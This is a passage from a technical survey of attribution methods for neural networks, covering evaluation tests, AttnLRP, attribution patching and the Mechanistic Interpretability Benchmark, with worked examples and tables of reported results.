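Deletion and insertion tests use such queries to judge a whole map. With a good map, removing the highest-scoring inputs first makes the output fall quickly, and adding them first to a blank input makes the output rise quickly.

The two tests can prefer different maps even for a very simple model. Let

f = 10 · max(x₁, x₂) + 3 · x₃

with all three inputs equal to 1. The first two inputs carry the same evidence, much as either of two visible wheels might be enough to identify a car. Map P ranks the inputs x₁, x₃, x₂, and map Q ranks them x₁, x₂, x₃.

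| Test | Map | Output after each step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, lower is better | P | 13, 10, 0 | 7.7 |
| | Q | 13, 3, 0 | 5.3 |
| Insertion, higher is better | P | 10, 13, 13 | 12 |
| | Q | 10, 10, 13 | 11 |

Q scores better on deletion because it ranks both copies of the main evidence first. P scores better on insertion because the second copy adds nothing once the first is present. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, draw the same distinction between a map that identifies a minimal set of sufficient inputs and one that identifies all the relevant inputs. They prefer to remove the lowest-scoring inputs first, which produces the same partial inputs as insertion, in reverse order.

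The results also depend on what replaces the deleted inputs, as the shift in Muzellec and colleagues' rankings showed. Any replacement can create images unlike those the network was trained on.

The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") is meant to avoid the problem by training a new network on images with the highest-scoring pixels removed. If the new network is still accurate, the map supposedly missed important information. But the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. If the removed pixels always form the exact outline of a bird, the outline still identifies the bird. Retraining also replaces the model whose decision the map was meant to explain, so ROAR measures what information remains in the data rather than what the original network used.

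Sixt and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than a random ranking in ROAR. But in Binder and colleagues' blurring test, guided backpropagation clearly beat integrated gradients. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete without the test, the replacement value and the model.

Comparisons of attribution methods often confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the layer it is applied to. Grad-CAM scores the coarse grid in the last convolutional layer, while most gradient methods score pixels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele applied the methods at the same layers. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive score fell on the photograph of the explained class. Gradient × input and integrated gradients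 did poorly at the pixels but came close to Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

In many image networks, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every position in a channel, so multiplying it by the activations and summing over channels gives the Grad-CAM map, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over other gradient methods therefore comes from the choice of layer, and users who apply another gradient method there get the same coarse resolution.

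### Tests with a known answer

Rao and colleagues also built a version of the grid in which the other photographs had no connection to the explained output. Any score on those photographs had to be an error in the attribution method, whereas normally the model could also be at fault.

Schwenke and Atzmueller used datasets built from the logical operations AND and OR for a similar purpose. When A and B are both true, either is enough to determine the label "A or B", but both are necessary for "A and B". They also included inputs irrelevant to the label and checked whether any scored higher than a necessary one. None of the methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every case, and many gave irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied widely.

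Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a physical system instead. The Lorenz-63 equations describe three quantities that evolve chaotically, and researchers often use them as a simplified model of the weather. Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict the three values a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99 per cent of the variation in the test data. They compared attributions for the network with reference values calculated from the equations alone.

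Higgs and colleagues used a different kind of reference for each family of methods: one for plain gradients, another for gradient × input and LRP, and a third for integrated gradients and SHAP, which need an explicit baseline. The families differed most clearly in the signs of their scores, and summing absolute values hid much of the difference. They conclude that the families measure different things and aren't better or worse approximations of one true explanation.

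They also found that the attributions could be furthest from the references where the network's forecasts were best. This is possible because a forecast can be accurate while its slope is wrong, as with the earlier sine function, whose ripple barely affects the output but dominates the slope. The references describe the Lorenz equations rather than the network, so a disagreement isn't necessarily caused by the attribution method. For the plain gradient, the backward pass computes the network's slope exactly, so any departure from the equations comes from what the network has learned.

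## Do they work on the inputs of language models?

On a grammar test with the language model Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP placed the word that decides the answer among its two highest-scoring tokens in 88 per cent of sentences. Gradient × input, which also takes one forward and one backward pass, did so in 37 per cent, and random scores did so in 24 per cent. The ranking of methods changes on other models, and an attribution map that does well on grammar can still be poor at predicting the effect of deleting a word.

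### One score per token

A backward pass returns a derivative for every component of a token's embedding, and an embedding in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 components. A single component means nothing to a reader, so the user has to combine the derivatives into one number per token. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to do this: the length of the gradient (or its square), the sum of its components, and its dot product with the embedding. The dot product is gradient × input added up over the components. Some studies average the products instead, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes, but this ranks the tokens in the same order.

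The choice can decide which token comes out on top. Suppose embeddings have only two components:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Sum of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | (2, 1) | (3, −6) | 6.7 | −3 | 0 |
| "good" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |

The length of the gradient shows how strongly the output could react to a small change in the token's embedding, but it has no sign. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding estimates the token's contribution compared with an embedding of zeros, and it can be negative. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) therefore uses the length to measure the size of a contribution and recommends the dot product to tell whether a token counted for or against a decision.

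The sum is harder to defend. A model could store the second component with the opposite sign and give the same outputs, as long as the weights applied to it also changed sign. The sum for "not" would then change from −3 to 9, while the length and the dot product would stay the same.

*ABLE* (2026) scores each token of a multiple-choice question for each answer option with the dot product. It uses gradient × input partly because the method takes one forward and one backward pass per sample. However, each option is a different continuation with its own gradient, so a question with four options takes four forward and four backward passes, which can run as a batch.

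### Explaining the difference between two logits

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model may give "are" a high logit because a verb is due, because "are" is a common word and because the subject is plural. The first two reasons also raise the logit of "is". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore proposed explaining why a model predicts a target token instead of a particular alternative, the foil. The explained quantity is then logit(are) − logit(is). With some invented scores, the effect looks like this:

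| Token | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Score for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| to | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| cabinet | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The map for "are" alone ranks "to" highest, while the map for the difference ranks "keys" highest and shows "cabinet" pushing the prediction towards the singular. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) defines its contrastive scores by this subtraction. With gradient × input and LRP, one backward pass from the difference gives the same result as subtracting two maps, but this doesn't hold for the length of the gradient.

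Yin and Neubig also tried erasing tokens, but warned that this may become intractable with long inputs and many foils. They are right about long inputs, but extra foils add almost no computation to erasure, because each forward pass returns the logits of all possible tokens. Computing gradients does require another backward pass for each foil.

### Softmax, normalisation and products

Softmax, normalisation and products of activations all distort gradient × input scores in transformers. As explained earlier, products double the total and normalisation makes the scores cancel. In Achtibat and colleagues' experiments, averaging many gradients with SmoothGrad or integrated gradients did not remove the noise from attribution maps for large transformers.

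Softmax causes a different kind of error. It turns the attention logits, which measure how well tokens match, into attention weights. Take two tokens and look at the weight on the first:

| Attention logits | Weight on the first token | Gradient × input for the first logit | Drop in weight if the first logit becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 10, 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
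| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, softmax has saturated, so the logit with nearly all the attention gets almost no score. In the second, the score is five times the actual effect. AttnLRP uses gradient × input for the softmax step, so it makes the same errors there. The older LRP rules, from *XAI for Transformers* (2022) by Ali and colleagues, avoid these errors by treating the attention weights as constants, but their scores then can't reflect why the model attended to one token rather than another.

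### A grammar test with a known answer

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on subject–verb agreement. They used Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". They identified the subject with the parser spaCy and treated it as the word the attribution map should highlight. Removing invalid or ambiguous cases left about 29,000 sentences. BERT models received the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the words before the verb. The methods explained the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, and the researchers counted only sentences that the model got right.

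The table gives the percentage of sentences in which part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "Gradient" means the size of the gradient, measured in whichever of two ways did better.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Older LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
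| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit is best, and the older LRP rules also beat AttnLRP. The plain gradient ties with AttnLRP on BERT-base but barely beats chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between models that consist of mostly similar parts. All five methods take two passes through the model, so they need nearly the same amount of computation despite the large differences in quality.

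The plain gradient also did poorly in a second test on a Llama model. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct according to their scores and calculated two measures. A good map should score high on one and low on the other. For the plain gradient, the gap between them was 10.8 points on short factual statements, 0.06 on film reviews and −3.3 on reading comprehension, so the map was close to useless on the last two tasks by this measure.

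It is fairly easy to get a high top-two score in the grammar test. A method that simply highlighted nouns would often succeed, because many sentences have only the subject and one distracting noun before the verb. Arras and colleagues also report the average of one divided by the subject's rank, and the two figures together give a range for how often the subject ranked first. On Llama-3.2-1B, that range was 67 to 74 per cent of sentences for AttnLRP and 17 to 38 per cent for the older LRP rules. AttnLRP's lead is therefore larger than it appears from the top-two scores.

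Even so, only 39 per cent of AttnLRP's positive score on that model fell on the subject. Some of the rest may be correct, because the answer key is based on English grammar and the model may use other clues. In "these keys to the cabinet", for example, "these" also reveals the plural, but the test counts a high score there as a mistake.

Mistakes in the answer key can change the results as much as the choice of method. Ferrando and colleagues used a similar test, but always took the first subject in the sentence as correct, even if it belonged to another verb. On GPT-2 small, they reported an average reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit. With the correct subjects, Arras and colleagues found 0.81.

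### Where LRP departs from leave-one-out

In a linear network without biases, LRP gives every input exactly its leave-one-out score, so it looks like a fast substitute for deleting tokens one by one. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this holds in models with attention.

Their first objection is that AttnLRP's attributions for a product depend on the order of multiplication, because it splits the relevance of each product equally between two factors. Let y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), so y = 24. If the program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ gets 12 and the intermediate product gets 12, which splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

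| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP rule, (x₁ · x₂) · x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP rule, x₁ · (x₂ · x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, so the scores from AttnLRP's rule depend on how the program is written. This violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Splitting the whole product at once would give each input 8, and You and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which LRP treats larger blocks of the attention layer as one step.

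To see the effect in a trained network, they built two small classifiers of handwritten digits with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. The classifiers left out softmax, which comes between the two products in a standard attention layer and prevents regrouping, so the experiment doesn't measure how much error the product rule causes in an ordinary transformer.

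You et al. also blame the softmax rule. They argue that the rule relies on the slope at the current logits, so it misses the large effect of removing an input when several logits are high and similar, as in the second row of the softmax table. They also argue that equal logits make LRP spread relevance evenly over inputs that contributed nothing. This second argument fits the rule less well, because the rule multiplies by the logit and gives no relevance to a logit of zero.

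The evidence comes from BERT fine-tuned to classify short sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The deletion gap in the table, where higher is better, compares the model's output when the lowest-scoring tokens are deleted first with its output when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
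|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Older LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, the older rules agree with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. Most of the improvement came from using them in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, there is almost no difference. The comparison doesn't show how much of the problem comes from softmax, because the older rules skip both the softmax step and the splitting of products between attention weights and values.

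Leave-one-out does worse than both versions of LRP on the deletion test, and on full reviews its gap is only about half as large. This is probably because long reviews are repetitive. If a reviewer writes both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either word alone changes little, so both get low leave-one-out scores even though deleting both would matter. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that LRP misdescribes the model. But a correlation of 0.26 is far too weak to use LRP as a shortcut for finding out what would happen without a particular word.

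### Scores for a token's position

Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP gave this information no score. In some models, the first layer receives the sum of a word's embedding E and a position vector P. The relevance R of the sum should then split in proportion:

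R(P) = R · P / (P + E)

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. With E = 3, P = 1 and R = 8, position gets 2 and the word gets 6. A map that reports only the word's share loses a quarter of the total.

Llama models instead store position by rotating each token's query and key, the vectors whose match determines attention, in every layer. The angle of rotation depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues assign half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query and key to the rotation, then add up these position scores over all layers. Their rules preserve the total relevance, but the final map includes only positive contributions, so it loses part of that total and can't show evidence against the prediction.

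The gains over AttnLRP were modest. The table shows results on tests that rebuild the text according to the scores, where higher is better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position scores only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

A second measure, based on the error in the model's output, improved more, by about 8 per cent on multiple choice and 3 per cent on next-token prediction. Bakish and colleagues also claim a 51 per cent reduction in this error for TinyLlama, but that figure is for the position-only version. The combined method reduced the error by 39 per cent.

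Position scores alone do about as well as AttnLRP. In Llama models, the position score comes from the relevance of the token's query and key, which both depend on the word as well as its position. The result is therefore good evidence that queries and keys carry useful relevance, but much weaker evidence that word order matters as much as the words.

### Explaining real mistakes

The tests so far used short texts or simple classification. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would lead to a correct answer. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits, which had to be greater than 1.

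| Benchmark | Task | Mistakes collected | Share suitable for analysis | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Only about a fifth of the mistakes met the conditions. Often no single replacement token could correct the answer, because the model could not continue correctly or the mistake had built up over several steps. The results therefore describe mistakes with a clear turning point.

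Tan and colleagues report that the input map alone was enough to reveal a cause in most of these cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma anyway. In its map, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing the comma, whereas in the 4-billion-parameter model it clearly did.

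A missing score can mean that the word didn't affect the model's output or that AttnLRP failed to detect its effect. For a prompt of this length, deleting the instruction and measuring the logit difference again would take one forward pass and help show which is true.

Even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance between layers, many mistakes in mathematics remained unexplained. In one case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. It correctly wrote 1.4 but then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. No input token is responsible for such an error, which arises in the calculation itself. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining it would require scores for individual neurons.

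People also have to judge whether a map "reveals" a cause. Two annotators at first classified the outcome the same way in 71 per cent of IFEval cases, 50 per cent of MATH cases and 47 per cent of EvalPlus cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88 per cent of EvalPlus cases.

Tan and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a masking test on 60 mistakes. They masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the older LRP rules and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which failed in a few cases. They did not report a result for masking random tokens, and the model may then produce another wrong token. But the methods rank in the same order as in the grammar test on Llama. Finding these tokens with leave-one-out would take more than 12,000 forward passes for the average GAIA2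 input and 55 for the average IFEval prompt.

Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval mistakes. The larger models corrected most of them, and the scores for the instruction, the task and the earlier part of the answer all became more negative, which means they shifted towards the right token. The researchers take this as evidence of genuine improvement. However, some of the shift follows from arithmetic, because AttnLRP's scores roughly add up to the logit difference and so must become more negative overall once the model gives the right token the higher logit. The change in the instruction's score is better evidence, because the instruction did not count against the wrong token in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

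## Do they find the important parts inside a language model?

Propagation saves the most computation when it is used to score a model's internal parts, but the fastest of these scores can be nearly useless. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that gradient × input ranked the parts of language models little better than chance on most tasks in a standard benchmark. AttnLRP, which needs the same number of backward passes, scored almost three times as high on average.

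### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much one internal component contributes to an output by giving it the activation it has on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should continue with "Spain", and the same prompt with "Beijing", which leads to "China". The model processes both prompts once, and the researcher stores the activations. The model then processes the Barcelona prompt again, but with one component's activation copied from the Beijing prompt. If L is the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China", the component's effect is

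effect = L(a_clean) − L(a_other)

where a_clean is the component's activation on the Barcelona prompt and a_other is its activation on the Beijing prompt. The component can be a neuron, an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer) or a whole layer.

Each component needs its own forward pass, because its new activation changes everything the model computes afterwards, and replacing two components in the same pass would measure only their joint effect. The pass can start at the component's layer, since earlier layers give the same results as before, but this saves only about half the computation on average.

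### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described as a faster substitute, estimates all these effects at once. Treat L as a function of one component's activation a. Close to a_clean, a straight line approximates this function:

L(a_other) ≈ L(a_clean) + (a_other − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

Putting this into the definition of the effect gives

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_other) · ∂L/∂a

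with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes supply the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass supplies the derivatives for every component. The table counts a backward pass as one forward pass.

| Components to score | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attention heads | 1,002 passes | 3 passes | 334 |
| 1 million neurons | 1,000,002 passes | 3 passes | about 333,000 |

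The numbers grow further when researchers score a component separately at each token position. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten passes a second, patching them one by one would take more than eight years for a single pair of prompts.

The formula is gradient × input applied to an internal activation, except that the gradient is multiplied by the difference in the activation between two prompts instead of the activation itself. Arora and colleagues remark that interpretability researchers rediscovered the older method and renamed it.

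Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide what to test first. A researcher can apply activation patching to the 100 highest-scoring neurons out of a million, which brings the total to about 103 passes. This exposes any neuron whose estimate is too high. A neuron whose estimate is far too low is never tested, so missed components are the more serious problem.

### Where the straight line fails

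Attribution patching can miss an important component when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and contributes 6 times the first token's attention weight to L. On the clean prompt, the attention logits are 10 and 0, so nearly all the weight is on the first token. Replacing the first token's key with the one from the other prompt would lower its logit to −10 and move nearly all the weight to the second token, so the true effect is about 6. But the slope of the attention weight at a logit of 10 is only 0.000045, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 6 × 20 × 0.000045, or about 0.005.

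To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the replaced query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the weight falls by almost exactly 1, and multiplying that change by the gradient of 6 gives the right answer. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

These methods can also miss a component whose effects largely cancel. Suppose replacing a component directly lowers L by 10, but also changes a later layer's output in a way that raises L by 9. The total effect is a reduction of 1. If the straight-line approximation overestimates the later layer's contribution by 10 per cent, it estimates the total as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

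GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the layer that reacts gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The sum is 11, so the final score is 1. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. GradDrop needs 12 backward passes here, although reusing intermediate results can reduce the computation to the equivalent of 6.5 passes.

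Kramár and colleagues tested the version with both repairs, which they call AtP\*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Even without repairs, attribution patching beat patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. Recomputing attention accounted for most of the further improvement for attention components. GradDrop recovered a few important neurons, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Of the three neurons for which GradDrop made the most difference, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

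AtP\* can still miss components. To check for this, the researchers patch random subsets of the low-scoring components. If the average result is nearly the same whether or not a subset contains a given component, that component's effect is probably small. This puts a statistical limit on what the estimates could have missed, without testing each component separately.

### Several gradients, or different rules

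Integrated gradients can replace the slope at one point with an average over several points. For internal components, it blends the two prompts' embeddings in several proportions and multiplies the average gradient at these points by (a_clean − a_other). If the attention logit in the example moves evenly from −10 to 10 as the blend changes, five steps give an estimate of about 5.2 and ten steps give 6.0, compared with the actual effect of 6.

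Arora and colleagues point out that this formula is not quite correct mathematically, because the activation changes by a different amount at each step. A stricter version, called conductance, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation over that step. In their tests, the two versions scored almost the same.

LRP offers a fix that needs no extra passes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with LRP's modified signal. Like the older LRP rules, RelP treats attention weights as constants, whereas AttnLRP also passes the signal through the queries and keys.

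*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP, March 2026) scores a model's components using a single prompt. It starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries this vector back through the layers. At each layer, the resulting vector is the direction in the model's internal representation that favours the target token. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that direction. LTP takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

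During the backward pass, LTP holds the activations fixed and divides the signal among the paths through each layer. By default, half of an attention layer's signal goes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. LTP is closely related to AttnLRP, whose equal splits lead to the same proportions and whose softmax rule LTP also uses.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares these scores with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each of 200 sentences, one of two named people gives something away, and the model must complete the sentence by naming the other. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

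| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of the scores | 0.80 |
| Heads shared by the two top-20 lists | 70% |
| Rank correlation, heads with a real effect | 0.905 |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |

About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise, which explains the last row. The second row matters more in practice. Six of the 20 most influential heads were missing from LTP's top 20, so someone who wanted to find all 20 would have to test heads further down LTP's list.

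A second test in the same paper set components to zero and then restored the highest-ranked ones first. LTP scored 123.5 on factual statements, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching, but the two were close on IOI, at 86.9 and 84.4. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations is a crude method, yet it scored higher than both on IOI, at 92.9, so the IOI result is a weak basis for choosing between them.

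LTP was 3 times as fast as activation patching on short factual statements and about 42 times as fast on longer reading passages (129 seconds compared with 5,371). The number of heads doesn't depend on the length of the text, so these runs probably scored tokens or token positions rather than heads. LTP explains only the target's logit, so it can miss components that help by suppressing competing words.

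### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) tests whether the highest-ranked components can together produce the model's behaviour. The part on locating components has 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one version, the components are attention heads, the input and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers). In the other, they are the connections between these parts.

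For each ranking, the benchmark keeps the top k components as they are and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a second prompt. With L again as the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the other answer, faithfulness is

Faith(k) = [L(k) − L(0)] / [L(all) − L(0)]

averaged over prompt pairs. Suppose L is 4 in the full model and −4 with everything replaced. If keeping ten components gives L = 2, their faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The main score, called CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of kept components rises from 0.1 to 100 per cent. A random ranking gets about 0.25, because faithfulness stays near 0 until half of the components are in place and then climbs to 1.

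Arora and colleagues ran many methods on the version with heads and blocks. The table shows average scores on the validation data and the number of passes for each combination of model and task.

| Method | Backward passes | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
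| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 |
| Activation patching | none; 63,000–144,000 forward | about 1.15 |

Integrated gradients improves greatly when the number of steps rises from five to ten, but more steps don't improve it further. Expected gradients does as well with a single gradient per prompt pair, taken at a random point between the two prompts. The scores are averages over hundreds of pairs, so together the random points cover the whole path from one prompt to the other. Smoothing the gradient therefore takes no extra passes for a ranking over a whole task, but this doesn't help explain a single output, because there is nothing to average over.

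RelP's low score seems to come partly from ignoring queries and keys. Restoring the path through them, without AttnLRP's other attention rules, raised the average only to 0.85. GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, softens the softmax during the backward pass so that saturated attention still passes on a signal. It scored 1.31, also with one backward pass per pair.

Gradient × input disagreed with the better methods mainly about MLP blocks, not attention heads. This may be because replacing a whole block changes the model more than replacing one head does, so a straight line is a worse approximation. Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda had suspected attribution patching would do worse on larger components. Tests by Arora and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B support this. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient × input scored 0.14 when ranking heads and blocks, slightly below a random ranking. When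 ranking single neurons, it scored 1.00 to 1.60, at least as good as integrated gradients on all four tasks.

How a method treats the sign of its scores also matters. The comparison separately lists attribution patching as Kramár and colleagues define it. On the eight combinations with results for both, it and AtP\* each averaged 0.87, while gradient × input averaged 0.50. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of their effects, which probably explains much of the gap. Such a ranking keeps components that work strongly *against* the answer, which would also explain why none of their results exceeds 1. The repairs in AtP\* made almost no difference here, although they required many more backward passes.

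Most of the other methods approximate activation patching, but several of them do better than it on the benchmark. Activation patching tests each component while all the others keep their clean activations, whereas the benchmark replaces most of the others. If two heads do the same job, each gets a score of zero because the other still does it, but a small set of components that contains neither will fail. Testing every combination would solve this, but even 20 components have more than a million combinations. Close agreement with activation patching, such as LTP's, therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank on the benchmark.

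### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka Attribution learns which components to keep. Each component has an adjustable score s, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method draws a random number k of components to keep and gives each component a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = σ(s + c)

where σ is the sigmoid. The method chooses the constant c so that the weights add up to k. It then blends each component's own activation with the one from the other prompt, using the weight for the first and the remainder for the second. A forward pass shows how well the blended model still gives the clean answer, and a backward pass shows how to adjust all the scores.

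If three components score 2, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. A component's weight never falls as k grows, so each larger set contains the smaller ones, like the nested dolls the method is named after. Because k keeps changing, the ranking has to work for small sets as well as large ones.

The method is closely related to the gradient methods it outperforms. Arora and colleagues prove that its expected first update under ordinary gradient descent is a form of integrated gradients, shifted so that the scores average to zero. Later updates differ because the current scores affect which components the next forward pass keeps. Without this learning, the same 500 passes gave a CPR of 1.33, about the same as AttnLRP. With ten times as many training steps, the full method reached 2.30.

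It beat AttnLRP in all 12 combinations on the separate test data, by 0.74 on average. The result is fairly stable, but not for every task. On one set of science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the run used for the main results scored 2.99, while three runs with different random seeds averaged 2.50.

Part of Matryoshka Attribution's lead comes from training for almost exactly what the benchmark measures. That is legitimate if the user wants to know which components can produce the answer together. Bilodeau and colleagues called for methods that optimise a stated task after proving their impossibility theorem. But this training produces one ranking for a whole task. A gradient or AttnLRP can also score the components for a single output, whereas Matryoshka Attribution would have to train again on that output.

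### What a score of 5.6 means

Arora and colleagues report an official score of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. These are CPR scores for the version that ranks connections. Keeping every component gives a faithfulness of exactly 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected connections do more than reproduce the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, where L was 4 in the full model and −4 with everything replaced, a faithfulness of 5.6 corresponds to L = 40.8. L is so much higher in the reduced model because the method has kept connections that push the output towards the answer and left out those that push it away.

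The researchers themselves criticise CPR for two reasons. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others. The area also depends mostly on large sets. Sets with up to a tenth of the components account for only a tenth of the width, even though researchers usually want to find small sets.

They therefore added a measure called compactness. It uses the share of prompts on which the reduced model still prefers the clean answer, and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in the number of components. The next table compares the two measures on the validation data. For connections, Matryoshka Attribution used 5,000 backward passes, and integrated gradients used 1,000 to 10,000.

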